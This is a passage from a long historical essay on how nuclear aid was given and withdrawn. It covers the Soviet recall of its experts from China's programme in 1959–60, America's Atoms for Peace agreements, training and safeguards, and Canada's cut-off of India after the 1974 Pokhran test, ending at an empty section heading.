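Khrushchev had so far cut off only one item, and according to Shen and Xia he at first meant the refusal only as a warning. In February 1959, while he was still angry about the Sidewinder, his government had agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel, two types of missile and blueprints for 51 kinds of equipment. At about the time of the June letter, the party leadership approved sending more defence specialists to China, including six who were to go that September for one or two years to train Chinese technicians in subjects such as missile guidance.

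Chinese and Soviet leaders quarrelled in October 1959. In February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow reported that Soviet officials were ignoring, delaying or refusing every request about nuclear weapons. Equipment and papers arrived more slowly, and the Soviet experts still in China could no longer give the Chinese key data.

The recall took about three months. In June 1960 the Soviet government withdrew its experts from the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing and stopped supplying research equipment. On 6 July eight specialists at a Beijing institute that designed nuclear plants received orders to go home early. Two days later the five specialists installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou left. By 23 August all the Soviet specialists in China's nuclear industry had gone, taking important blueprints and other papers with them.

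Song Renqiong, who had led the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry, wrote in his memoirs that some Soviet experts left important documents with their Chinese colleagues. The Soviet government therefore could not recover all the documents by order, even while its own staff were still preparing to leave.

In June 1959 the Soviet leaders promised that their experts would concentrate on China's nuclear industry, but by August 1960 all those experts had left. Moscow withdrew its other advisers from China that summer too, so the recall was part of a general break between the two countries, not a result of the test ban.

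### Thirty projects in September 1960

The Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 industrial projects for its nuclear programme. Shen and Xia give figures for how far these had progressed by September 1960.

| Position in September 1960 | Projects out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 9 |
| Mechanical design finished or nearly finished | 16 |
| Mechanical design unfinished | 14 |
| Equipment supplied in full or nearly in full | 13 |
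| Shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials | 9 |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to 30. Nine projects were complete and nine had shut down. In the other twelve, Chinese engineers had something to continue with. Seventeen projects did not have all or nearly all of their equipment, but only nine closed for lack of Soviet supplies. The other eight presumably carried on with Chinese substitutes or were still at the design stage. The figures come from Chinese officials, including an editor of the official history, and partly from a Defence Ministry paper of May 1963. By then China had an interest in showing how much harm the withdrawal had done, so the count of closures may be too high.

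A project with unfinished drawings could be worse off than one with missing machines, because Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the key technology and often had to restart such projects from scratch. The plant for making reactor fuel elements was one of the hard cases. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, scholars at China's National University of Defence Technology, found that China had to solve the plant's design, process and installation problems on its own.

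The withdrawal ended the continuing services and the deliveries of materials, including the promised uranium gas, so China had to make its own. Machinery that had already arrived stayed and went into use. The Soviets recovered some of the documents but none of the skills, because the Chinese they had trained at Dubna, in Beijing and in Soviet institutes were still at work.

### Why China built a uranium bomb first

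China had planned to make both kinds of fissile material, enriched uranium at Lanzhou in the north-west and plutonium at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert. Construction at Lanzhou began in 1958 with Soviet help, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*. Jiuquan was to have a large reactor and a reprocessing plant.

When the aid stopped, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was much closer to completion than the plutonium facilities at Jiuquan. According to the official Chinese history, which Ichikawa quotes, the main part of the Lanzhou plant was basically complete and most of the other equipment was in place. At Jiuquan, workers had dug the pit for the reactor and had just finished pouring concrete for its base, and nobody had yet decided how to go ahead with the reprocessing plant. China could get enriched uranium by finishing one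 plant, but for plutonium it still had to build both the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Ichikawa thinks this partly explains why China gave priority to a uranium bomb.

The timing mostly supports him. An essay on the programme's management, *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, dates the decision to concentrate on uranium to April 1960, before the recall, and attributes it mainly to the lack of progress at Jiuquan. China's leaders were responding to how far construction had come under Soviet guidance, and the experts' departure only confirmed their choice. They later halted work at Jiuquan, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). After work resumed, China began producing plutonium in 1966, and the museum dates the first weapons-grade product to September 1968. Both dates may be right, since chemists still have to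 separate plutonium from the used fuel.

Lanzhou is also the best measure of what a nearly finished plant lacked. The Soviet installers left in July 1960, and *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* dates the plant's first usable product, uranium enriched to 90 per cent, to 14 January 1964. In the three and a half years between, Chinese staff had to complete the installation, supply the uranium gas and learn to run the plant by trial. Lanzhou worked by gas diffusion, which Liu and Liu count among the technologies that Moscow held back, although Soviet veterans remembered sending the machines. Both accounts can be true if the machines came without the knowledge needed to make their most difficult parts.

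### The tests of 1964 to 1967

At a party conference in July 1959, Zhou told the leaders of the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, that China would start from the beginning and do the work itself. He expected the bomb to take eight years. The ministry aimed to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five, and have a stock of atomic bombs in eight, which meant 1962, 1964 and 1967, counting from that summer.

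China rehearsed the explosion without the uranium in November 1963. On 16 October 1964, at the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang, it set off a uranium bomb with the force of 22,000 tonnes of TNT. The test came five years and three months after Zhou's instruction, close to the ministry's middle target. The eight-year target was for a stock of bombs, so this first explosion did not meet it. Mao had been less ambitious in June 1958, at the height of Soviet aid, when he told the military leadership that ten years would be enough for atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles.

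China quickly developed a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its force from joining light atoms. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) dates the first test to 28 December 1966, and a far larger one followed on 17 June 1967. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts only the second, but even that came just 32 months after China's first atomic test, compared with almost four years for the Soviet Union and more than seven for the United States.

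Soviet help contributed little to China's hydrogen bomb and may have delayed it. Liu Jie, the minister, asked the head of a visiting Soviet team about the difference between atomic and hydrogen bombs, found none of the answers satisfactory, and concluded that Moscow would not share the technology. In December 1960 the Institute of Atomic Energy therefore set up a small theory group, which grew to nearly 40 people. When the physicist Peng Huanwu's group at the weapons institute turned to the hydrogen bomb in 1963, it began from the "layer cake", a Soviet design of 1953 that added some fusion to an atomic bomb. Zhang writes that it is still unclear how Peng obtained the model, which lacked some of its data. He suggests that it came either through the 1957 accord, which had promised China a sample, or from the Soviet experts who helped design a related plant in 1958.

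After about a year, the group concluded that the layer cake could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. Chinese designers tried it again in the first half of 1965, and the calculations were again disappointing. They also searched American and Soviet newspapers going back to 1945, bringing them back by the jeep-load. This took special permission because foreign papers were closed to the public. They found one sentence, saying roughly that the American physicist Edward Teller had a brilliant idea. Chinese physicists worked out the principle themselves, and China met its target of a test by 1968 more than a year early.

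The cut-off could not take back what China had learned about the Soviet layer-cake design, and that knowledge sent capable people in the wrong direction. They recovered because they had become good enough physicists to see that the model was wrong. In this case, the trained people were worth much more to China than the documents.

### How much the Soviet aid mattered

China's official nuclear history, published in 1987, describes Soviet aid as insufficient and credits the bomb to the country's own efforts. One of its editors, Li Yingxiang, had directed the general office of the ministry that built the bomb, and the editors dedicated the book to the industry's founders and builders. Their bias makes their description of Lanzhou more credible, because editors who wanted to praise self-reliance had little reason to exaggerate how much was standing there when the Soviets left.

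According to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, Liu and Liu found that Soviet engineers supervised the building of the Tuoli reactor and adjusted its equipment but never handed over the initial designs they had promised. Liu and Liu concluded that, thanks to the programme's own strengths, China was still on course after the Soviet departure to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965. The essay draws a stronger conclusion, that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid at all. That does not follow, because the programme could have been on course in 1960 as a result of aid it had already received. The complaint about the reactor designs also does not fit easily with the official history, according to which Chinese engineers took part in examining the Soviet design. Perhaps the Chinese could inspect the drawings but not keep them.

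Ichikawa and the Soviet veterans stress the breadth of the aid, and the machinery at Lanzhou is evidence for their view. Some Soviet leaders and scientists went further and claimed to have shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years. That would mean China could not have tested a bomb before 1979 without Soviet help. But China's physicists worked out the hydrogen bomb almost unaided in about six years, so a 15-year delay to the simpler atomic bomb is very hard to believe.

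Shen and Xia take a position between these. They judge that the withdrawal may have slowed China's progress considerably but did not stop it. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, which leaves open whether it would have succeeded later.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, departs furthest from the Soviet view. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) judges that the split put China's programme on a successful path that would have been unlikely if China had continued to rely on Soviet help. He makes this judgement in passing, in an article that mainly disputes the American belief that China succeeded by imitation and theft. The layer cake and the Soviet habit of sending old equipment give his view some support. The nine closed projects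 count against it, since the withdrawal plainly delayed China. For the split to have been a net gain, continued dependence would have had to hold the programme back even more.

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. The Soviet veterans compare it with a China that never had any aid. Liu and Liu mostly ask whether China could finish the job from where it stood in 1960. Hecker imagines the aid continuing. It is quite possible that China would have needed many more years without any aid, that it had enough by 1960 to finish alone, and that rationed aid after 1960 would have helped only a little.

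### What an estimate of the delay would need

Nobody has published a well-supported figure for how long the withdrawal delayed the first test, but the letter of June 1959 provides a rough starting point. Soviet experts then thought that China needed at least two years to produce fissile material, so the middle of 1961 at the earliest. The uranium came in January 1964, two and a half years after that. This gap is only a rough guide to the delay, because the forecast could have been wrong in either direction. Two years was a minimum, and large plants often run late, but Soviet leaders also had a reason to overstate the wait, because they were arguing that China did not need the bomb model yet.

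Even if the forecast was right, the withdrawal did not cause the whole gap. Mao's Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that began in 1958, led to a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, research at the main weapons base slowed drastically. Members of the programme were starving in the early 1960s, and in 1961 Chinese officials debated whether to continue it. The loss of the Soviet experts would have had its greatest effect in the same years, so the dates alone cannot separate the two causes.

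Estimating the delay would require the schedules of individual projects before and after August 1960 and, most importantly, evidence of which of the nine closed projects the first bomb depended on. If all nine belonged to the plutonium route or to later stages, their closure did not delay the 1964 test, and any delay depends on what happened at Lanzhou. Historians would need that plant's installation and trial records to see how many months went to work that Soviet installers would have done faster and how many were lost to shortages of food, power or staff.

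They would also need Soviet records showing what Moscow would have sent if the experts had stayed. By 1960 Soviet officials were refusing most requests, so a fair estimate might have to compare the withdrawal with a small amount of continuing aid rather than with the aid promised in 1957. The estimated delay would then be smaller.

New evidence has come mostly from the Chinese side. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes how former staff of the programme began in the 1990s to publish memoirs with local presses and on the internet, and how Hui Zhang used them in a 2025 history that revises the standard accounts. Such memoirs can show who solved a problem and when. They are less useful for estimating how soon it would have been solved with outside help, because the people who solved it are poor judges of that.

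Other foreign help complicates the comparison further. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Qian Sanqiang, the head of the Institute of Atomic Energy, spent the summer of 1959 in East Germany with Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union on the American bomb project. It says they went over the American plutonium bomb in detail. If this is true, then within weeks of the cancellation China had replaced part of what it would have learned from the cancelled model. Historians would have to establish what Fuchs told Qian before they could estimate how much the loss of the model set China back.

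### How Moscow lost its hold

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, wrote in a memoir that the decision to withhold the model was a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union without leverage. He already knew the outcome when he wrote this, but the sequence of events supports his view.

A supplier has leverage over a recipient while it can still withhold something the recipient wants. In 1957 the Soviet Union had nearly everything China wanted, and China gave it diplomatic support in return. By June 1959 China had already received much of the enrichment machinery, training and lectures. Had Khrushchev stopped the aid in early 1958, China would have had a research reactor and some trained physicists but no enrichment plant.

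The way the Soviet leaders refused to send the model wasted much of their remaining leverage over China. They called the halt temporary, which might have given China a reason to behave better in the hope of still getting the model. But they made the later decision depend on the attitude of the Western countries at Geneva, which China could not influence, and their letter did not say what Mao could do to earn the model. The recall of 1960 then ended the remaining services, which were the last thing Moscow could threaten to withdraw.

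The withdrawal clearly strengthened Chinese resolve, though by how much is hard to measure. China code-named its first atomic bomb 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959, and project workers wore badges with the number. In November 1959 Marshal Nie Rongzhen recommended that China rely mainly on its own efforts for new materials and treat foreign aid as secondary. Zhou told the ministry to shrink some programmes to concentrate on the most urgent problems. During the debate of 1961, Mao insisted that the work continue even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers.

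Much of this determination predated the letter. Mao had said in January 1955 that China could succeed alone if it had to, and in October 1956 Nie told his missile specialists that they would proceed with or without Soviet aid. The cut-off settled an argument about method, since planners no longer had to weigh a Chinese solution against the hope of a Soviet delivery. It also gave tired and hungry staff a grievance that motivated them. Shen and Xia say only that the withdrawal may have reinforced Mao's determination, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

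After the withdrawal, the Soviet Union still knew exactly where the Chinese sites were, because its engineers had helped to choose and build them. That knowledge was as hard to take back as what China had learned about enrichment. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Chinese leaders feared an attack and ordered a new, secret centre for weapons design at Zitong, with many of its buildings underground.

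Khrushchev eventually accepted that the Chinese had learned enough to build a bomb. On 3 October 1964 he told Aiichiro Fujiyama, a visiting Japanese politician, that they would be able to explode one because the Soviet Union had given them the equipment and they had seen how Soviet specialists worked. China tested its bomb thirteen days later. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from office two days before the test, and Zhou compared it to a farewell firework for him.

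## How Atoms for Peace spread reactors, training and documents

The Soviet Union gave most of its early nuclear aid to China and a few other allies. The United States offered smaller amounts to almost any friendly government that asked, and by mid-1959 it had nuclear agreements in force with more than 40 countries. President Eisenhower had instead proposed an international store of uranium in 1953, which would have kept the scarcest part of nuclear aid under guard.

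### The bank that Eisenhower proposed

Until 1954, American law kept almost all nuclear technology secret. In 1946 the Truman administration offered to put atomic energy under an international authority with powers to inspect and punish, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. That August, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that effectively banned exports of nuclear material and technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

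In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations that the nuclear knowledge several countries then had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute ordinary uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allot it for farming, medicine and electricity. Contributions could start small, and the plan could begin without the worldwide inspections that earlier talks had failed over.

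Eisenhower hoped that these contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993) describes the contributions as weapons-grade uranium, but Eisenhower did not mention a grade. His National Security Council later recommended setting aside uranium-235 of less than weapon quality for small reactors abroad.

### Agreements between two governments

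The agency took more than three years to create. Governments agreed its statute in 1956, and the IAEA began work in 1957. American officials did not wait for it. In August 1954 Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. By December the government had planned several interim programmes. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) lists them, including a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, help with research reactors and their enriched fuel, and extra courses at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

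These stopgaps became the main programme. The United States signed a separate agreement for cooperation with each country. The first, with Turkey, took effect on 10 June 1955, and 17 more had taken effect by 11 August. These dates come from a progress report for the year to June 1959, written by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran American nuclear work. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, sent it to the council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

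The report's text gives a total of 43 agreements with 41 countries and the city of West Berlin, 30 covering research and 13 covering power. Its appendix lists 44 agreements with 42 countries because it includes South Vietnam, whose agreement took effect a day after the reporting year ended. The Arms Control Association dates more than two dozen agreements to within a year of Eisenhower's speech, but this must be too early, because no agreement on the 1959 list was in force until 18 months after the speech.

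The IAEA's bank, meanwhile, had barely begun to operate. Eisenhower had offered it about 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in 1956, but the agency did not sign the agreement to draw on this until 11 May 1959. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The agency's first fuel project was a Japanese research reactor, for which Canada donated three tons of natural uranium. By then the United States had already distributed 286 kilograms of uranium-235 abroad. Critics complained that the two-country agreements undercut the agency. The AEC and the State Department replied that most of the agreements predated the agency and had worked well. Governments with uranium preferred to deal with their customers directly, and the agency's early role was training, exchanging information and writing safety rules.

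### Papers and libraries

The United States shared documents more freely than reactors or training. In 1955 it helped pay for the first international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. According to GAO's *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, 1,428 delegates from 73 nations exchanged more than 1,000 papers there. The United States and other countries had previously classified much of the information in those papers. A second Geneva conference in September 1958 drew 2,135 papers, more than a third of them American.

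The AEC also sent a complete set of its unclassified documents to any country in the programme that asked. Between 1954 and 1968 it supplied about 60,000 documents to each of 87 libraries in 62 nations and five international organisations, or roughly five million copies in all.

The AEC controlled this flow by deciding what to declassify, using guides it coordinated with Britain and Canada. It released enough information to design, build and run civilian power reactors and the plants that process their fuel, including information on heavy-water manufacture and a considerable amount on reprocessing. It kept weapon designs secret, along with some details of how it processed fuel from military reactors. The AEC could control information only before publication, because afterwards anyone could read the papers, including people in countries that had made no commitments.

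By publishing almost all its civilian nuclear information, the United States left itself little to trade. According to a history of foreign assistance by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, officials acknowledged by the early 1970s that virtually all the government's technical information on peaceful uses was available to any nation. They were surprised when allies refused to share their own information or asked to be paid for it.

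### Schools for foreign engineers

Between 1948 and 1954, only about 40 foreign students took the basic course in handling radioisotopes at Oak Ridge. By the end of 1959, more than 2,500 people from 70 nations had finished or were receiving training at Atomic Energy Commission sites.

| Programme | Years | Foreign participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne International School | 1955–1960 | 413 | 44 |
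| Argonne International Institute | 1960–1965 | 256 | 29 |
| Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology | 1959–1965 | 115 | 26 |

The total of 2,500 is less certain. The report that Lay forwarded records 1,021 foreigners on formal courses and more than 800 in individual programmes by June 1959, or about 1,800 altogether. Six months of new arrivals would hardly explain the difference, so the two figures probably cover different groups.

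The Oak Ridge course gave graduates in engineering or physical science their initial training in nuclear engineering. They spent nine months on academic work and three on specialised practice, either running reactors or assessing their hazards. Argonne's school covered the production of reactor materials, the design and operation of reactors, and the processing of used fuel. It encouraged countries to send small groups whose members would specialise in different areas and together take home an understanding of the whole field. Soviet rules for lecturers in China had been meant to prevent this kind of pooling. Argonne could encourage it because the AEC had already cleared everything the school taught.

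The teaching could still do harm despite that clearance. Oak Ridge's 1962 syllabus included both enrichment and reprocessing. In all, a few hundred foreigners studied such key technologies. In 1979 the GAO could not establish how deeply the courses had gone, because it had little more than old course descriptions.

Working in a laboratory probably taught more tacit knowledge than any course. From 1955 to February 1977, about 13,500 foreigners from outside the Soviet bloc took part in research at laboratories owned by the AEC or its successor. A few dozen of them did unclassified research related to reprocessing or enrichment at three national laboratories. In 1969 the AEC called training the laboratories' most important product after their research results.

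Argonne's former students included a chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission and a head of South Africa's atomic energy board who also managed the country's uranium enrichment company. GAO selected these men as examples, so their careers do not show what a typical student did. The AEC had tracked its early students, but by 1979 neither the responsible departments nor the laboratories routinely recorded where former trainees worked. The government closed its own schools in 1965 mainly because universities were offering similar courses, and fear of weapons played no part in the decision.

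### Research reactors and their fuel

In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor abroad, up to $350,000. Nineteen countries had received the full amount by June 1959. The grant covered nearly half the estimated $750,000 cost of South Vietnam's reactor, but only about 8 per cent of the $4.3 million that Sweden's was expected to cost. American firms had 17 research reactors running overseas by then and another 16 under construction.

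The programme's most generous period ended in 1962. By then, according to the NRC, the United States had made grants for 26 research reactors. The NRC and GAO both put the total at about $9 million, but they differ on how many countries benefited. The NRC says "19 other nations" received laboratory equipment, which would make up to 45 countries, while GAO counts 35 in all. The simplest explanation is that about ten countries received both kinds of grant.

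The AEC also sold or leased fuel for the reactors. In the year to June 1959 it began leasing heavy water, which it had previously only sold, for research reactors, and enriched uranium for certain reactor experiments. A lease gives the supplier a stronger claim to the material than a sale does, because the supplier still owns it. The AEC offered enriched fuel for power reactors on deferred payment, for projects with a combined capacity of up to 500,000 kilowatts.

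The United States made its best offer to Euratom, the atomic energy community that six Western European countries had founded in 1957. The partners planned about a million kilowatts of nuclear power by 1963, or 1965 for more advanced designs. The United States promised long-term fuel supplies, reprocessing services and, for ten years, an assured market for the reactors' plutonium, which would have given utilities a commercial reason to sell it. But Europe had more coal than it could use, and by early 1961 the programme had drawn only one proposal for a power plant.

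### Why Washington gave so much away

Competition with Moscow was the most urgent reason for the United States to share nuclear technology. American officials saw that the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear help too, and they feared this would give it a propaganda victory in developing countries. They also wanted continued access to foreign uranium and thorium. Canada and Britain were becoming commercial rivals, and American companies hoped to establish a world market while they were still ahead.

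Training was attractive because it cost little and carried few risks for the supplier. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, resisted exporting small power reactors because he feared that poorly trained operators might cause a disaster and damage American prestige. Courses for engineers carried no direct risk of an accident, and as power reactors proved slow to develop, training and advice replaced hardware as the main aid offered for diplomatic purposes.

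Officials also hoped to steer countries away from weapons. Subsidised enriched fuel helped American reactors, which were cooled by ordinary water, outsell foreign designs that ran on natural uranium. The NRC reports that officials thought these sales advanced non-proliferation because buyers of American fuel were subject to American and IAEA safeguards.

The AEC wanted both to lead the field and to keep foreign customers dependent, and these aims conflicted over heavy-water reactors. Foreign governments liked these reactors because they need no enriched fuel. The AEC responded by working towards closer cooperation on them with Canada, and representatives of Sweden and Euratom joined an American design study. The agency would hardly have done this if its first concern had been to keep customers dependent, so the wish to lead the field probably weighed more.

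Officials in Washington knew about the risk. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, warned a State Department official that without effective international controls even a country like India would start making nuclear weapons once it was producing plutonium.

The Soviet Union ran a parallel programme in Eastern Europe under agreements it signed with its allies in April and May 1955. Over the next 10 to 15 years, Ichikawa reports, it helped them set up 12 centres for reactor research and training, 16 particle accelerators and five laboratories for radiochemistry and isotopes. By 1959 Romania, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and Hungary had each received a 2,000-kilowatt research reactor. Outside the bloc, Moscow had helped Yugoslavia and Egypt with reactors and made offers to at least 14 other countries. American officials saw this as an imitation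 of Atoms for Peace, while Soviet officials had justified it to their leaders as an answer to American aid. Moscow also claimed that the nuclear material it supplied to its allies came with "no strings attached", which made it harder for Washington to insist on conditions.

### What recipients had to promise

Under the 1954 Act, a recipient had to promise not to use American exports to develop weapons. American policy also "ordinarily" required countries that received fissile material or reactors to keep accounts, admit inspectors, accept IAEA safeguards once these existed, and send used fuel to American plants for processing. The rule on used fuel was potentially the strongest because it removed the plutonium before the recipient could separate it. However, the Arms Control Association judges that American officials did not enforce these rules very strictly and that other suppliers had looser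 ones.

International safeguards came later than the exports. The IAEA's board first formally considered them in June 1959, four years after the first American agreement took effect. The Indian member led the opposition, and the board put off a decision until September. The United States was itself inspecting reactors of up to 100 megawatts and thought periodic visits would be enough for the next year or two. It expected to need resident inspectors later, at complex sites such as reprocessing plants.

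American officials started with simple cases, partly so that governments would find inspection easier to accept. They also needed other suppliers to demand the same terms, or customers would buy elsewhere. By 1959 the supply of natural uranium exceeded demand. Most of the major Western producers were prepared to apply common safeguards if all the others did, but France left open whether it would apply them to its own exports.

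The conditions were uneven across the five parts of aid.

| Part of aid | What the United States supplied | Conditions after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium, heavy water | Peaceful-use pledge; for fissile material also accounts, inspections and, ordinarily, return of used fuel |
| Equipment | Research reactors, laboratory equipment | Peaceful-use pledge; accounts and inspections for reactors |
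| Documents | Conference papers, technical libraries | None on published papers |
| Skills | Courses, research posts | None on what trainees did with them |
| Continuing services | Fresh fuel, reprocessing, visiting experts | None needed, since the supplier could stop |

The agreements guaranteed in general terms that cooperation would serve peaceful purposes, and a lawyer might argue that this covered the later work of people trained under them. But foreign citizens could study nuclear engineering in the United States even if their country had no agreement or had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

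Officials told GAO that they were not worried, because the government had already cleared the information and other countries could also teach it. Over the years they had also reasoned that even trained specialists could not build a bomb without enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This was true, as China's wait for the Lanzhou uranium suggests, but some of the training covered how to produce that material. Safeguards on American uranium would not have stopped a trainee from helping to build a plant that used his own country's ore.

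The first attempts to attach conditions to training came in the late 1970s. In 1977 the IAEA limited its fellowships in sensitive technologies to people whose home countries accepted safeguards on the facilities that would benefit. By the end of 1976 it had sponsored 65 fellowships in reprocessing, in 11 host countries, and the new rule did not apply to the people who had held them. The American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 restricted exports of unpublished information about enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. A year later GAO was still asking how the restriction applied to a foreign student in an American classroom who helped reach a new finding from published material.

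## What suppliers recovered when they cut off India, Iran and others

Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 largely because India had set off a nuclear explosion four years earlier. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States spent eight years trying to impose new terms. Neither country got the reactor or the plutonium back. Suppliers have had more success recovering reactor fuel, usually when the recipient agreed to give it up.

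### A Canadian reactor with American heavy water

The reactor, called CIRUS, stood at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, and first ran on 10 July 1960. It was based on NRX, a Canadian research reactor, used natural uranium fuel and heavy water, and could produce 40 megawatts of heat. The "US" in its name probably refers to the American contribution. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme, gives the full name as "Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water". The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, gives it as "Canada-India Utility Services".

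Canada and the United States asked India for little in return, and neither agreement ruled out a "peaceful" explosion. According to the National Security Archive, the Canadian agreement had minimal safeguards, which left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives from the reactor's used fuel. David Schneider, a diplomat at the US embassy in New Delhi, reported in a cable on the day of India's test that India had agreed in 1956 to use the American heavy water for research into atomic energy and for its peaceful uses (*Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974).

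Indian engineers learned a good deal from CIRUS before it started. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme, wanted the reactor to run on Indian-made fuel. According to *Powering the Nation* (2005), an official history from India's Department of Atomic Energy, technicians at Trombay made their first fuel element in June 1959. Canada tested two Indian rods in its NRX reactor, and the history claims they were the best the Canadians had ever had there. India made half of the first load of fuel and Canada supplied the rest. Canada never had much control over CIRUS through its fuel, because India had some uranium and could already turn it into rods.

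The engineers also acquired tacit knowledge that was not in the Canadian drawings by solving problems the design had not prepared them for. The Canadian reactor, NRX, took its cooling water from the Ottawa River and used it once. Trombay had little fresh water, so CIRUS recirculated purified water in a closed loop and cooled it with seawater. Solids settled on the fuel and blocked the flow, the fuel's metal cladding often failed, and algae grew in a 4,000-cubic-metre storage tank. The staff cleaned the fuel with chemicals, thickened the cladding and brought the reactor to full power by 1963.

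### Canada's alarm and the test of 1974

Canadian inspectors who visited Trombay in June 1968 saw data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), a news report on the declassified American documents, says they were worried because the operators had left fuel in the reactor only briefly, which yields plutonium suitable for weapons. The Canadians told American diplomats that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. According to Schneider's cable, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board judged in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

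The United States and India disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the AEC, told his Indian counterpart in January 1967 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapon test. In November 1970 the AEC repeated this in a note and added that using plutonium from American-assisted facilities for such an explosion would break the agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

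India could cite the United States' own peaceful nuclear explosions. The AEC's Project Plowshare looked for civilian uses for nuclear explosives, and in 1967 the AEC set off a 29-kiloton device under New Mexico to release natural gas. It shared technical data from these experiments through the IAEA. American officials therefore had to argue that an explosion they called peaceful in New Mexico would be a weapon test in India. The argument was reasonable, because a country's first explosion shows that it can make a bomb, even if the explosion also has a civilian use. But the agreements contained no such rule, and India never accepted the American interpretation.

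The suppliers knew about this disagreement for years and continued their aid. Canada kept building a power reactor in Rajasthan after its inspectors' alarm and completed it in 1973. American intelligence agencies paid less attention to India as the test approached. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes an official post-mortem finding that their reporting on the subject "fell off" during the 20 months before the explosion.

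India exploded its nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 18 May 1974. The government put the force at about 12,000 tonnes of TNT, and later estimates range from 8,000 to 12,000. It called the explosion a peaceful experiment that might help in finding oil and gas. The Indian ambassador in Washington, T. N. Kaul, told journalists that India had used only its own technology, material and staff, and had not broken any agreement. The claim about material was hard to defend, because the plutonium came from CIRUS.

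The American heavy water gave the United States a possible legal complaint, but officials did not rush to make it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (August 1974) recommended trying to establish whether India had used American heavy water to make the plutonium. It also advised waiting until the United States had finished seeking assurances about Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American reactors. Tarapur needed regular deliveries of enriched uranium, so the United States could still influence what happened there, whereas at CIRUS it could only ask about plutonium that India had already used.

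### The Canadian cut-off

Four days after the explosion, Canada's external affairs minister, Mitchell Sharp, suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material to India. He also told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that designed the reactors, to stop cooperating on reactor projects. According to Lance Noble's chapter in *Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a conference volume edited by Huntley and Sasikumar (2006), Canada began in December 1974 to require every buyer to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise. The new rule closed the gap in the wording for future customers, but India had already used it.

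The two governments then tried to revive the Rajasthan project. They began talks in March 1975 and initialled an agreement a year later, but Canada ended cooperation for good on 18 May 1976, the second anniversary of the test. Noble writes that Canada did so because India refused to allow inspections at reactors other than the two Canadian power reactors. The Indian foreign secretary, J. S. Mehta, blamed Canadian domestic politics and called the decision a "breach of faith", since India had been willing to accept stronger safeguards at Rajasthan. These accounts are compatible, because India offered more control over plants that Canada could still help with, while Canada wanted control over the whole programme, including what India had built by itself.

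CIRUS kept running after the cut-off. Canada could not remove a radioactive reactor from Trombay without Indian consent, and India did not need Canadian fuel to operate it. The reactor closed in 2010, more than three decades after the cut-off. India had agreed to shut it as part of a wider nuclear deal with the United States, which offered India a return to international nuclear trade. By then India had long had a replacement in Dhruva, a larger research reactor of Indian design that first ran in August 1985.

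### American fuel as a bargaining tool

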